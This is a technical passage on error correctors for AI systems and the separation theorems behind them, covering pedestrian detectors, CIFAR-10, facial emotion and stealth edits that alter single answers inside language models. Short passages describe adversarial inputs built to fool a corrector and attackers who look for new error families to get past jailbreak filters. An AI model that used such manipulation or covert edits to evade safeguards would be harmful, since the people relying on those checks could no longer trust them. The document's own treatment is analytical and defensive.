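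If one pair in a million is inseparable, log₂ of the probability is about −19.9 and the intrinsic dimension is about 19, however many numbers each vector contains. About one input in a million would then trigger, by mistake, a corrector whose plane passes through a typical error. In a service that handles ten million requests a day, each such corrector would be triggered by mistake about ten times a day.

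Sutton and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension at various layers of three language models, Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B, using 20,000 prompts sampled from Wikipedia. The intrinsic dimension was usually far below the length of the feature vector, which is 4,096 for Llama 3 8B. It was low in the early layers and highest about halfway through the model. The researchers use it to bound how often an edit to a model will act on the wrong prompt.

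The sample size limits what we can learn from such an estimate. From 20,000 prompts we can form 400 million ordered pairs. The largest finite estimate is about 28, which the formula gives if only one pair fails. If none fails, it gives infinity. A finite estimate is still informative, because in a uniform ball of 100 dimensions we would almost never see a failing pair in a sample of that size.

The result also depends on where the engineer places the origin. If the whole cloud lies far from it, ⟨x − y, y⟩ is almost equally likely to be positive or negative, and the formula gives a dimension near zero even for a cloud that fills thousands of dimensions. One of Sutton and colleagues' editing methods therefore subtracts the average vector first. The threshold δ also affects the result. Points on the surface of a sphere can always be separated at δ = 0, so the formula gives even the surface of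 an ordinary globe infinite dimension. For vectors scaled to length one, only a negative δ, which demands a margin, gives a useful comparison.

Gorban and colleagues made a similar measurement on 13,233 photographs of 5,749 well-known people. A neural network called FaceNet turned each photograph into 128 numbers, which they reduced to 57 components and whitened. With α = 0.8, 31% of the photographs were inseparable from at least one other. When they ignored pairs of photographs of the same person, the figure fell to 0.4%. They then scaled the vectors to length one and compared the failure rates with those of points spread evenly over a sphere. The 57 components behaved like 14 to 16 dimensions when they counted all pairs, and like 19 to 27 when they counted only pairs of different people.

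The failures were also concentrated in a minority of the photographs. At α = 0.8, about 16,000 pairs failed, or nearly four for each of the 4,058 photographs involved, while the other 69% of photographs had no failures. Two of the pairs that failed even at α = 0.99 consisted of identical images labeled with different names. No plane could have separated them, and Gorban and colleagues traced the problem to labeling mistakes.

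### Errors that are not random draws

The results on face data point to the assumption that matters most for safety, which is that the error is drawn at random, independently of where the correct cases lie. The excluded-volume theorem requires this, though it places almost no restriction on the correct cases themselves. But a real error often occurs because the input resembles something else.

A detector that reports a litter bin as a pedestrian probably does so because the bin's vector is close to those of real pedestrians. Training encourages this by pulling together the vectors of inputs that the network treats as similar. With α = 0.8, a correct case lies on the error's side of the plane if its distance from the error is less than a fifth of the error's distance from the centre. A random point in 60 dimensions would almost never be that close, but a real pedestrian in a similar pose might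 be. The engineer can raise α to exclude the pedestrian, but the corrector will then miss more variants of the litter bin.

Even a widely scattered error can fail the separation test if it depends on a correct case. *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* gives an example. Let the correct case y be a random corner of a cube centred on the origin, and make the error x by either setting each coordinate of y to zero or leaving it alone, with equal probability. In 100 dimensions, x has about 10³⁰ possible positions for each y. Yet x·x always equals x·y, so x always fails the test. Another plane would separate the two points, but the quick formula does not find it.

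Failed corrections are harder to absorb when the errors share a cause. Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors, and each has a 1% chance of being inseparable and so uncorrectable. If the chances are independent, about ten errors will be uncorrectable, and rarely more than 20. If all 1,000 errors come from the same fogged camera lens, there may be a 99% chance that every one is correctable and a 1% chance that none is. The average number of uncorrectable errors is ten in both cases, but in the second the system can lose its whole safety margin at once.

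An opponent can cause more harm by choosing the error deliberately. Every point on the line between the centre and a correctly handled case y lies in the excluded ball of y. The ball's tiny volume makes an error unlikely to land there by accident, but it doesn't stop someone from searching for one that does. The opponent still has to find a real input whose vector lies in the ball and that makes the system fail, and how hard that is depends on the system.

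Random noise can partly make up for data that doesn't meet the theorems' conditions. Grechuk and his co-authors consider 100,000 points in arbitrary positions, each shifted at random within a small ball. If the shifts reach half the radius of the cloud of points, all the points are separable in 1,000 dimensions with a probability of at least 99.98%. If the shifts reach only a tenth of the radius, the bound gives no guarantee in 10,000 dimensions and a probability of at least 96% in 20,000. The shifts must also fill every dimension, which is hard to reconcile with real data whose measured dimension is in the tens. They also calculate each separating plane from the point's position before the shift, which an engineer would not normally know.

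### Whether the distribution can be known

In 2021, Gorban and colleagues wrote that we almost never know the distribution of high-dimensional data unless we make strong simplifying assumptions, and that this could devalue many probabilistic results, including their own. They mention the radical view that "there is no such thing as a general multivariate probability distribution", since nobody can observe one.

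Cutting each axis of a 50-dimensional space in half produces about 10¹⁵ cells, so even a billion recorded inputs would leave almost all of them empty. A lump that holds one ten-millionth of the probability would most likely be missing from a sample of 100,000. An engineer therefore cannot confirm SmAC by inspecting data, although a sample with many near-duplicates can show that it fails.

Gorban and colleagues respond by suggesting a different starting point, in which data form compact clumps in an infinite-dimensional space and statements hold "almost always" instead of with a calculated probability. They say this picture is not a theorem, and it doesn't settle whether a particular error lies inside a clump of correct cases.

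Measuring failing pairs avoids part of the problem, because it doesn't require knowing the density. But two random Wikipedia prompts seldom concern the same subject, so testing them tells us little about whether an error can be separated from a correct answer to nearly the same question. A more relevant test compares recorded errors with the correct cases most similar to them. For a single corrector, the engineer can also count false triggers on correct cases that were not used to build it. If there are none in a million, the true rate is below about three in a million with 95% confidence, provided that the cases are independent and future inputs come from the same source.

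## Removing false alarms from a pedestrian detector

The first full test of a corrector used a pedestrian detector. Gorban and Tyukin ran the test with Richard Burton of the chip designer ARM and Ilya Romanenko of the imaging company Spectral Edge, and they reported it in their 2016 paper on one-trial correction. They counted how many correctly handled cases a corrector spoiled, instead of estimating that risk from a theorem.

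The detector is now out of date. Pop and Roman's *Pedestrian Detection Techniques for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reports that the miss rate on a standard American benchmark fell from 68% for an early method based on edges to about 5% for an adapted neural network. Researchers still work on false alarms, but often by changing the detector itself. *A Full-Stage Refined Proposal Algorithm for Suppressing False Positives* (2025), for example, changes how a detector proposes and filters regions of the image.

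### The detector and the added neuron

The team trained VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 11 layers of adjustable weights, to decide whether a picture shows a pedestrian. The training set held 114,000 pictures of pedestrians and 375,000 of other things, each 128 pixels square. The test set held another 10,000 of each. The team lacked the hardware and time to train deeper versions of the network. The trained network classified every training picture correctly, according to the journal version of the paper by Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2019).

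The software searched each video frame by sliding a window across it at several scales, passing the contents of each window to the network, and discarding duplicate detections. The team then compared the remaining detections with the pedestrians' true positions and counted any detection without a pedestrian as a false alarm.

The corrector was a single artificial neuron at the end of this process. Whenever the network reported a pedestrian, the neuron applied its linear test to the 4,096-number feature vector and cancelled the detection if the vector lay beyond the plane. Because it could only cancel detections, it could do harm only by cancelling a real one. That may cause a car to miss a person ahead, which is usually worse than the needless braking a false alarm may cause.

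### One false alarm at a time

The first type of corrector used the perpendicular plane from the ball theorem, placed through the false alarm. The team built these correctors for randomly chosen false alarms from the test set, then tested each one on the false alarm it targeted and on the 114,000 training pictures of pedestrians.

Every corrector removed its target, but on average over 25 experiments they kept only 97.9% of the true detections. Removing one false alarm therefore also removed about 2,400 true detections, and ten such correctors could remove up to a fifth of the total.

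If the data had filled a 4,096-dimensional ball evenly, the expected loss would have been zero. Under Sutton and colleagues' formula for intrinsic dimension, a 2.1% failure rate corresponds to a ball of only four or five dimensions. The comparison is rough because the formula assumes that errors and correct cases come from the same distribution.

The loss was so high because the cloud of feature vectors was far from round. The cloud's principal components are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the data vary along them. Two standard rules for deciding how many components matter gave 13 and 45, out of 4,096.

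A two-dimensional example shows why the shape matters. Suppose the correct cases are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 10 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second, and the error lies at (5, 1). Its first coordinate is ordinary, but its second is ten standard deviations from the average. The naive plane is nearly perpendicular to the first axis, because 5 is larger than 1, and about 30% of the correct cases fall beyond it. Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which moves the error to (0.5, 10). The plane is then nearly perpendicular to the second axis, along which the error is unusual, and practically no correct case lies beyond it.

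The Fisher discriminant includes this rescaling, but the team could not apply it to all 4,096 dimensions. The pedestrians hardly varied in some directions, and dividing by a spread close to zero greatly amplifies noise. The team therefore kept only the leading principal components, trying 50 and then 2,000.

With either number, each of the Fisher correctors for 25 randomly chosen false alarms removed its target and kept all 114,000 pedestrians. The team had already used these pictures to calculate the covariances, so the result does not show how often the correctors would lose new pedestrians. Zero losses among 114,000 new pictures would have put the true loss rate below about 1 in 38,000 with 95% confidence.

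### Twenty-five false alarms on one neuron

The team next asked one neuron to remove 25 false alarms together. They calculated its weights as

w = (Σ₁ + Σ₂)⁻¹(m₂ − m₁)

where m₁ and Σ₁ are the average and covariance matrix of the pedestrians, and m₂ and Σ₂ are those of the false alarms. They set the threshold at the lowest-scoring of the 25, so that the neuron would catch them all. What remained to be seen was how many pedestrians it would cancel as well.

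The neuron always rejected some real pedestrians when it used 50 principal components. With more than 87, it removed all 25 false alarms and kept all 114,000 pedestrians. It is unclear how the team could have drawn the 25 false alarms from the training set, since the network had supposedly made no mistakes on it.

Gorban and colleagues attribute the need for more components to the plane moving towards the centre as one neuron takes on more errors. With 25 unrelated errors, the plane is a fifth as far from the centre as the errors are. If the pedestrians were normally distributed after whitening, and the errors were about as far from the centre as typical pedestrians, the data would need roughly 460 dimensions for all 114,000 pedestrians to fall on the other side of the plane. About 87 were enough, so the errors must have had something in common or been unusually far from the centre.

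In 2018, Gorban and Tyukin extended their theorem to groups of errors and found that the guarantee need not weaken as the group grows if the errors are positively correlated. If every error is at distance 1 from the centre and every pair has a cosine of 0.25, the plane through them stays at least 0.5 from the centre, however many errors there are. In the pedestrian test, a weak correlation, with an average cosine of about 0.18 (an angle of about 80 degrees), would be enough to explain the result.

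### Three films

The team also ran the detector on three films that were not used to train it. They shot the first in Nottingham with an action camera and took the others from collections published by the French research institute INRIA and the Swiss university ETH Zurich.

On the Nottingham film, a Fisher corrector built on one false alarm removed it without losing any real detections. As the team built the corrector on more false alarms, it gradually lost more real detections. The team had picked the false alarms at random, without grouping similar ones.

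For comparison, they trained a linear support vector machine, which finds the plane with the widest gap between the two groups. As the number of false alarms grew, they had to increase the penalty for misclassified training points to keep the separation perfect. The table gives the results for a single neuron trained this way.

| Film | Frames | False alarms removed | Real detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
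| Nottingham | 435 | 13 of 189 | 0 of 2,896 |
| INRIA | 288 | 31 of 31 | 1 of 490 |
| ETH | 1,208 | 9 of 9 | 118 of 4,288 |

On INRIA, the corrector removed every false alarm and lost only 0.2% of the real detections. Gorban and colleagues describe performance on the other films as similar to Nottingham, but the ETH result is much worse. The detector was already right in 99.8% of its reports on that film, and the corrector cancelled 118 real detections, 13 for every false alarm it removed. That doesn't mean it missed 118 people, because a detector that misses someone in one frame may find them in the next. Even so, few owners of a driver-assistance system would accept losing that many real detections to remove so few false alarms.

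The number of errors on the neuron can't explain the difference, since 31 errors led to one lost detection and nine led to 118. The position of the errors relative to the pedestrians in each film must matter too. The team trained the correctors against pedestrians from the training set, and those in the ETH film may have looked different enough for some to fall on the wrong side of the plane. If so, a corrector that does no harm on stored cases can still lose correct detections in a new place.

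### False alarms that the corrector was not built on

On the Nottingham film, the Fisher corrector removed significantly more false alarms than were used to build it. When it was built on only a few, it lost few real detections. The support vector machine generalised less, but it lost real detections much more slowly as the number of errors used to build it grew. Gorban and colleagues therefore think the Fisher corrector is better for fixing a small number of errors, which they expect to be the main use of correctors.

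The Fisher formula computes its plane from averages and covariances, so the plane faces the direction the errors share, and other errors with the same features tend to fall beyond it. A support vector machine depends mainly on the cases nearest the boundary. It can tilt the plane to avoid rejecting particular pedestrians, but its plane is fitted more closely to the errors it was trained on.

The errors may share features partly because they come from one short film. At 30 frames a second, 435 frames last less than 15 seconds, so the same lamp post or shop window could cause a false alarm in dozens of frames. A corrector that recognises the same lamp post a moment later has generalised, but only to a very similar image.

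*Knowledge Transfer Between Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues, 2018) describes a later experiment on the same film with a much simpler detector, which applied 2,016 weights to measurements of the edges in each picture. The detector produced about 2,000 real detections and 800 false alarms. A larger neural network checked these detections and labelled the mistakes. The team built correctors from 90% of the false alarms and held back the other 10% to serve as new errors, repeating the experiment with ten random splits.

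The correctors removed almost all the false alarms used to build them, and the better of two versions kept nearly all the real detections, even though none had been used to build it. But among the held-back detections, the share that were real rose only slightly. This is a weak result because the random split put neighbouring frames in both sets, which made the held-back errors unusually easy to correct. The false alarms were mostly uncorrelated in this detector's feature space, which may explain why correcting some of them removed few of the others.

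The correctors still did better on held-back errors than raising the detector's own threshold, giving fewer false alarms for the same number of real detections. Building them took about 24 seconds on a laptop, nearly all of it spent preparing the data, compared with several minutes to retrain the simple detector and hours to retrain the larger network.

### Recovering missed pedestrians

Cancelling false alarms does not recover the pedestrians a detector misses. VGG-11 found 2,896 of the 4,039 full-figure images of pedestrians in the Nottingham film. A corrector could in principle add the missing detections, and Tyukin and colleagues tried this with their simpler detector.

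The team collected 717 windows that the detector had only narrowly rejected. According to the larger network, 307 contained pedestrians and 410 did not. They took the feature vector of one missed pedestrian and placed a plane perpendicular to it, at various distances from the centre. Any window whose feature vector lay beyond the plane would then count as a pedestrian.

| Distance of plane | Missed pedestrians recovered (of 307) | New false alarms (of 410) |
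|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 137 | 169 |
| 0.10 | 87 | 86 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 35 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 14 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0 |

With the plane at 0.05, the corrector accepted 45% of the pedestrians and 41% of the other windows, little better than accepting windows at random. At 0.25 it was selective but recovered fewer than 3% of the missed pedestrians. At 0.30 it recovered only one, presumably the example used to build it. A corrector built from one example could therefore be selective, but it did not recognise missed pedestrians in general.

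### New scenes and deliberate errors

The team trained a new corrector for each film, so the experiment does not show how a corrector built in Nottingham would perform in Zurich. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) cites earlier findings that pedestrian detectors lose accuracy between datasets because of differences in city, viewpoint, crowd density and how much of each person is hidden. Such differences could shift the feature vectors a corrector depends on. The corrector might then miss similar false alarms in a new city or cancel real detections, as happened on the ETH film.

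Gorban and colleagues expected a second neuron to reduce the loss of real detections when one corrector handles many errors, but they left testing this for later. They also did not test correctors accumulating over months of use, when the small losses from each would add up.

All the false alarms in the experiment were accidental. An attacker could look for objects that trigger the detector but whose feature vectors fall just short of the plane. A more dangerous attack would use clothing or a printed pattern to push a real pedestrian's feature vector beyond the plane, so that the corrector cancelled a correct detection. Pop and Roman list deliberate manipulation of the input among the open problems for pedestrian detectors, with or without a corrector.

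## Correcting families of errors in an image classifier

On the Nottingham film, a corrector removed false alarms that it was not built from, probably because one short scene kept producing similar ones. Engineers want a corrector built from a few errors to reliably remove the rest of their family. Whether it does depends on how similar the errors in the family are and how far they lie from correctly handled cases.

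### How many examples a corrector needs

Suppose every member of a family lies at distance 1 from the centre of the data, and any two members have a cosine of 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees. They have something in common but otherwise differ at random. An engineer averages k known members and places a plane perpendicular to that average. A new member extends

0.25 / √(0.25 + 0.75/k)

in the direction of the average, so the plane must be no further out than this to catch it. The table combines this distance with the cap bound from the ball theorem, ½(1 − r²)^(n/2), for correct cases spread evenly through a 50-dimensional ball.

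| Known members | Furthest plane that catches a new member | Correct cases beyond the plane |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | at most 10% |
| 3 | 0.35 | at most 1.8% |
| 12 | 0.45 | at most 0.19% |
| very many | 0.50 | at most 0.04% |

Averaging helps because it keeps what the errors share and cancels their differences. One example is enough for a tighter family, with a cosine of 0.8, because a plane at 0.8 catches the new member.

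### Separating a whole cluster

The first separation theorems assume that data has no dense clusters, but families of similar errors form such clusters. In 2021, Gorban and colleagues proved new theorems that treat each cluster as a unit. In the simplest version, every cluster is a small ball of radius R inside the unit ball. The theorem gives the probability that a single plane separates an entire randomly placed cluster from all the others, with that cluster on the plane's outer side.

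The proof again uses an excluded ball, a region where the centre of the new cluster must not fall. For single points, its radius is at most 1/(2α), where α sets the margin. For clusters, the limit rises to

1/(2α) + R(1 + 1/α)

because both clusters now have some thickness. The argument works only if this number is below 1, since otherwise the excluded ball may be as large as the whole space. Even with no margin (α = 1), R must therefore be less than a quarter of the radius of the space.

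Gorban and colleagues give figures for R = 0.1 and α = 0.9, allowing the density of cluster centres in n dimensions to be up to 1/0.9ⁿ times that of an even spread. In 50 dimensions, a random cluster is separable from 30 others with 99% probability. The number of other clusters rises to about 92,600 in 100 dimensions and 858 billion in 200. In 25 dimensions, the theorem doesn't guarantee separation from even one other cluster. Clusters are harder to separate than single points because they have thickness. With the same settings, a single point in 100 dimensions would be separable from about 9 × 10¹⁸ others. But a cluster may contain any number of cases, because the theorem separates the whole small ball.

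Real clusters are often elongated. Pictures of one lorry from many angles, for example, may form a long, thin cloud. Elongation need not make separation harder, because a straight segment lies entirely on one side of a plane if both its ends do. Separating a point from 1,000 segments is therefore no harder than separating it from 2,000 points. Gorban and colleagues extend the result to ellipsoids that are long in a few directions and thin in the rest. The result can fail if an ellipsoid's long axis points towards the centre of the data, because the ellipsoid may reach the centre. For this reason, the theorem requires the cluster's position to remain uncertain even when its orientation is known.

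The guarantees for ellipsoids are weak. The formula in the proof requires nearly 500 dimensions to guarantee a 99% probability of separating one ellipsoid from 1,000 others, and Gorban and colleagues describe these estimates as far from sharp. They also prove that compact clusters leave a classifier vulnerable to very small changes in its input.

Zhang considers two whole classes, such as cats and dogs, instead of one cluster among many. His theorem requires the classes to have different averages, and each class's total variance across all coordinates to stay within a fixed limit as the dimension grows. Each class shrinks to a narrow band around its average when projected onto a random direction. The distance between the two averages shrinks at the same rate, so extra dimensions don't make the bands easier to tell apart. Zhang recommends starting from the line that joins the averages and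 adding a little randomness. This keeps the averages apart, but the argument for narrow bands covers only random directions, and the classes may vary widely along that line.

### The multi-corrector

A single plane copes badly with many unrelated errors, so Gorban and colleagues propose a multi-corrector, which gives each family of errors its own plane. It works as follows:

1. The engineer collects known errors and sorts their feature vectors into clusters. The first version used k-means, a standard method that assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres until the groups settle.
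2. For each cluster, the engineer computes a Fisher discriminant between its errors and the correct cases, and chooses a substitute decision.
3. When a new input arrives, a program called the dispatcher finds the most suitable cluster and passes the case to that cluster's corrector.
4. If the feature vector lies beyond that corrector's plane, the corrector replaces the system's decision.
5. When someone reports a new error, the dispatcher updates the clusters, and the corrector responsible for the error recalculates its plane.

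The dispatcher adds a new way to fail. If it sends a case to the wrong corrector, the error may get through even though another corrector would have caught it.

Gorban and colleagues warn that adding many correctors gradually uses up the advantage of high dimension, so later ones are less likely to succeed. They compare this to technical debt, the maintenance work that builds up from quick fixes in software. They propose retraining the original system from time to time on data labeled by the corrected system, so correctors delay the need for retraining but don't remove it.

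### Teaching a network about trucks

Gorban and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. They trained a neural network on every class except trucks. It correctly labelled 84% of its 45,000 training images and 73% of the test images. Training took about ten and a half hours on a laptop.

The task was to add trucks as a new class without retraining the network. For each image, the team combined the outputs of four late layers into a vector of 393 numbers. They used all 5,000 truck images in the training set, as many as the network had seen for each of the other classes, so the experiment shows that a corrector can add a class without retraining, but not that it can learn one from a few examples.

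The tested algorithm also differs from the general design in that it sorts the ordinary cases into clusters and keeps the trucks together. Gorban and colleagues first centred the data on the average truck, kept the 20 directions in which trucks varied most, and rescaled these so that trucks varied equally in each. They then divided the other images into clusters and computed a plane between each cluster and the trucks. To classify a new image, the corrector found the nearest cluster and checked which side of its plane the image was on. It assigned images on the cluster's side to the old classes and labelled the rest as trucks.

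Using several clusters gave a better balance between recognised trucks and false alarms than using one, but the improvement levelled off at about ten clusters. When the team kept 100 directions instead of 20, the advantage of multiple clusters shrank. This fits the theory, since a single plane can separate more in a higher-dimensional space.

With 300 clusters, the clusters were so small that each plane depended on only about 170 images on average. In 100 dimensions, the corrector overfitted its training images but still did about as well on new images as it did with ten clusters. In 300 dimensions, its performance collapsed because 170 images are too few to estimate how 300 coordinates vary together.

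Building the corrector took 1.32 seconds with 10 clusters and 20 directions, and 37.7 seconds with 300 of each. Despite this speed, Gorban and colleagues do not present correctors as a replacement for deeper retraining.

### Predicting the network's mistakes

In the second experiment, the corrector had to predict which of the network's answers on the nine original classes were wrong. The team built it from the network's mistakes on the training images (about 7,200, given an accuracy of 84%). With ten clusters and 20 directions, it caught about 70% of the errors on new images and left about 70% of the correct answers alone.

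At those rates, the corrector would raise many false alarms. The nine classes have 9,000 test images, and at 73% accuracy the network gets about 2,430 of them wrong. The corrector would catch about 1,700 of these errors but also flag about 1,970 correct answers. Accuracy on the remaining images would rise to about 86%, but the system would have set aside 41% of all images. A corrector with the same rates would be nearly useless for a network that gets only 1% of its answers wrong, since about 98% of the flagged answers would be correct.

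Gorban and colleagues note that 20 dimensions should be too few. For α = 0.8 and a 99% success rate, their theorem for single points covers only 121 correct cases, far fewer than CIFAR-10 contains. They suggest that the number of clusters matters instead of the number of images. This is possible if the clusters are very tight. With an even spread and no margin, the cluster theorem covers 12 clusters of radius 0.1 in 20 dimensions. But the corrector is right about 70% of the time, far from the near-perfect separation in the theorems, so its success may not need this explanation.

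Unlike the pedestrian corrector, which targeted a few particular errors, the CIFAR-10 corrector had to cover every kind of mistake the network made. Many of these mistakes probably involved images near the border between two classes, where correctly and incorrectly classified images have similar feature vectors.

### Restoring a missing emotion

In *Error correction in multiclass image classification of facial emotion on unbalanced samples*, Lebedev, Kazantsev and Stasenko (2025) repeated the missing-class test with photographs of faces. For each of seven emotions, they trained a network on the other six, then used a corrector to restore the missing one. Their corrector used gradient boosting, which adds many small decision trees in sequence, each reducing the errors left by the earlier ones. The experiment therefore tests the idea of an external corrector but not the separation theorems,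 which concern flat boundaries.

The table shows what share of the missing emotion's images each corrector recovered and how many images of other emotions it wrongly gave that label. The last column shows how accurately a network trained on all seven emotions classified the missing one.

| Missing emotion | Examples used | Recovered | Other images mislabelled | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
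| Happiness | 1,477 | 81% | 9.5% | 90% |
| Neutral | 791 | 59% | 7.2% | 90% |
| Surprise | 426 | 52% | 1.5% | 78% |
| Disgust | 208 | 48% | 2.9% | 74% |
| Sadness | 616 | 24% | 2.3% | 78% |
| Fear | 101 | 24% | 0.1% | 43% |
| Anger | 216 | 20% | 0.2% | 67% |

Small percentages in the fourth column can mean many mistakes, because the other emotions together make up most of the data. The disgust corrector recovered 106 of 220 test images and mislabelled about as many images of other emotions. The number of examples doesn't fully explain the differences between emotions, since the share recovered was twice as large for disgust as for sadness, with a third as many examples.

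The side effects varied by class, which an average over all classes would hide. The happiness corrector turned 12.4% of the correct answers for sadness and 9.7% of those for anger into errors, but only 1.1% of those for fear. Lebedev and colleagues conclude that correction takes far fewer resources than full retraining but is less effective.

### Guarantees that do not depend on dimension

An engineer can avoid assumptions about the shape of the data by counting how often a corrector works on labelled examples. Tyukin and colleagues turned this into a method with guarantees in 2024. For each label the original system can give, they choose a formula, not necessarily linear, that reduces a feature vector of any dimension to a single score. They then set a threshold so that a chosen share of the known errors, say 90%, scores at or below it. The corrector rejects every decision that scores at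 or below the threshold.

The 90% applies to the known errors, and the rate for new ones may be lower. A standard result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, limits the difference. With M independent examples, the measured and true shares differ by more than ε at some threshold with a probability of at most 2 exp(−2Mε²). If Δ is the chosen share, a new error is therefore rejected with a probability of at least

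(Δ − ε)(1 − 2 exp(−2Mε²))

for any ε between 0 and Δ, and the engineer can pick the ε that gives the highest value. With Δ = 0.9, ten known errors guarantee a rejection rate of only 46%. A hundred guarantee 73%, and a thousand guarantee 84%.

A corrector could meet this guarantee by rejecting every decision. Tyukin and colleagues therefore give a second bound, on how often the corrector accepts a correct decision. This bound depends on how much the scores of correct and incorrect decisions overlap. If they overlap heavily, the bound still holds but is very weak.

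The team tested the method on a neural network that sorted photographs of broken Roman pottery into five types of vessel. The network classified about 42% of 887 test images correctly. The correctors accepted only 157 of its answers, of which 108 (69%) were right. They rejected about 90% of the errors, but also about 70% of the correct answers. That may suit an archaeologist who can examine the rejected pieces by hand, but it would not work for a system that has to answer every time.

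For two of the five types, the correctors let through more errors than the guarantee allows, 58% against a limit of 39% and 73% against a limit of 46%. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to the small test set, which contained only 12 and 15 errors of these types. Chance could easily explain the first result, but a rate as high as the second would occur only about 3% of the time if the true rate were exactly at the limit. The theorem also requires the scoring formulas to be chosen independently, but the team acknowledges using the same images to choose them and to set the thresholds. This may have made the correctors look better on the training images than they were.

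The journal version, *Coping with AI errors with provable guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024), adds a test on moderating language model responses. Its bounds remain valid when some classes become more or less common after release. But if the images within a class change, the engineer must update or replace the corrector.

### Patch width and the number of patches

The cap bound also shows how many patches it would take to deal with every possible error. The calculation below follows from Gorban and Tyukin's bound but is not their own. It assumes that correct cases are spread evenly through a 50-dimensional ball. The last column is the whole ball divided by the largest share that one patch can cover, ignoring the tiny region in the middle that no patch reaches.

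| Distance of plane from centre | Directions covered | Random cases that trigger the patch | Patches needed to cover the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | within 37° | at most 4 in a trillion | at least about 250 billion |
| 0.5 | within 60° | at most 4 in 10,000 | at least about 2,700 |
| 0.3 | within 73° | at most 5 in 100 | at least 22 |

A patch at 0.8 is harmless because it covers almost nothing. Wider patches reduce the number needed but disturb more correct cases. In a service that handles ten million correct requests a day, a single patch at 0.5 could trigger by mistake nearly 4,000 times.

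If errors are scattered as evenly as correct cases, building more patches doesn't help, because the share of new errors that any set of patches catches equals the share of correct cases it disturbs. A million patches at 0.8 would catch at most four in a million new errors. The engineer can still fix each error already seen, but doing so prevents almost no new ones.

Suppose instead that all of a system's errors cluster into 1,000 families, each tight enough to fit beyond one plane at 0.8. A thousand patches, one per family, would then catch every error and disturb at most four in a billion random correct cases. This works only if the families also lie away from the correct cases, which the errors in the CIFAR-10 test apparently did not.

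When the intrinsic dimension is lower, full coverage takes fewer patches, but each patch does more harm. In 20 dimensions, about 54,000 patches at 0.8 could in principle cover the ball. However, each might be triggered by up to 2 in 100,000 random correct cases, which is several million times as many as in 50 dimensions.

Even when errors are clustered, an engineer has to see at least one error from a family before building a patch for it. With 100 equally common families, about 37 will still be unseen after 100 recorded errors. Seeing them all takes about 520 errors on average, and many more if some families are rare.

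The engineer can use a standard formula, the Good–Turing estimate, to predict what share of future errors will come from families not yet seen. It divides the number of families seen exactly once by the total number of recorded errors. If 1,000 errors include 50 that resemble no other, the share is about 5%. The estimate assumes that future errors arise in the same way as past ones, so it does not apply if an attacker searches for new families, as people do when they try to get past filters trained on a few jailbreaks.

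## Editing single answers in a language model

A corrector for a classifier can cancel or replace a wrong label, but a language model writes its answer token by token, so a correction has to make it write different text. Sutton and colleagues do this inside the model with what they call stealth edits. One neuron detects the feature vector at the end of a particular prompt, and a separate set of weights then steers the model towards the corrected answer. They intend each edit to change only the answer to that exact prompt.

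### Detecting the prompt and supplying the answer

A language model passes its feature vectors through a stack of blocks, each of which adds something to the vector. In the blocks that Sutton and colleagues edit, this takes two steps. The first matrix of weights, W₁, has one neuron in each row, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. An activation function turns strongly negative sums into roughly zero and lets positive ones through. The second matrix, W₂, has one column for each neuron, and the block adds that column to the vector in proportion to the neuron's response. Apart from a gating term that some models include, the block computes

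x + W₂σ(W₁η(x))

where η rescales the vector to a standard length and σ is the activation function.

To edit a block, the team does the following:

1. Run the prompt through the model and record τ, the direction of the feature vector at the last token.
2. Find the neuron with the smallest weights, which probably matters least, and overwrite it with a detector for τ.
3. Search for a vector that makes the model write the corrected answer when the block adds it. The search uses gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of ordinary training, but adjusts only this one vector.
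4. Put that vector in the detector's column of W₂.

For a feature vector z, rescaled to length one, the detector computes

α(z·τ − 1 + θ)

where θ sets how wide a region it covers and α amplifies the result. The team used θ = 0.005 and α = 10,000. The edited prompt then produces a sum of 50, while a prompt whose vector is perpendicular to τ produces −9,950, which the activation function reduces to practically nothing. The detector responds only to vectors within 5.7 degrees of τ. This is a very narrow patch compared with a plane at 0.8 of the radius of a ball, which covers every direction within 37 degrees.

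Llama 3 and Mamba have no adjustable thresholds in these blocks, so the team found a direction in which nearly all feature vectors extend equally far. A weight along that direction adds almost the same amount for every prompt and can therefore serve as the threshold.

### The jet-pack block

Overwriting neurons is a poor way to make thousands of edits, since each edit destroys a small part of the original model. Sutton and colleagues therefore designed an extra block to insert into the model, which they call a jet-pack. It has one row of W₁ and one column of W₂ for each edit. An engineer can undo an edit by deleting its row and column.

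The jet-pack also subtracts the average feature vector of ordinary prompts from its input before rescaling the input to length one. This spreads out the directions its detectors have to distinguish.

Two edits can interfere if their prompts have similar vectors, because each prompt may trigger the other's detector. The engineer can find such pairs before release by comparing all the detectors with each other, which takes one matrix multiplication. One fix is to remove one of the edits, and another is to narrow its detector.

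### The selectivity theorem

For any fixed edited prompt, Sutton and colleagues prove that a random prompt triggers the edit with a probability of at most

2^(−(1 + n)/2)

where n is the intrinsic dimension of the random prompts' feature vectors, based on how often two of them fail to be separable. The threshold in its definition is 2θ(θ − 2), or about −0.02 for θ = 0.005.

The proof uses two random prompts. If each triggers the edit with probability p, both do so with probability p². When both do, their vectors lie within 5.7 degrees of τ, so they are within 11.5 degrees of each other. By the definition of n, two random prompts are that close with probability 2^(−(1 + n)). So p² can't exceed this number, and taking the square root gives the theorem.

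To guarantee at most one false trigger in a million prompts, no more than one in a trillion random pairs of prompts can be close enough for one to trigger an edit made for the other. This requires an intrinsic dimension of about 39. If a jet-pack holds 4,000 edits, their risks add up, so keeping the same overall limit means each edit can be falsely triggered at most once in four billion prompts. This raises the required dimension to about 63.

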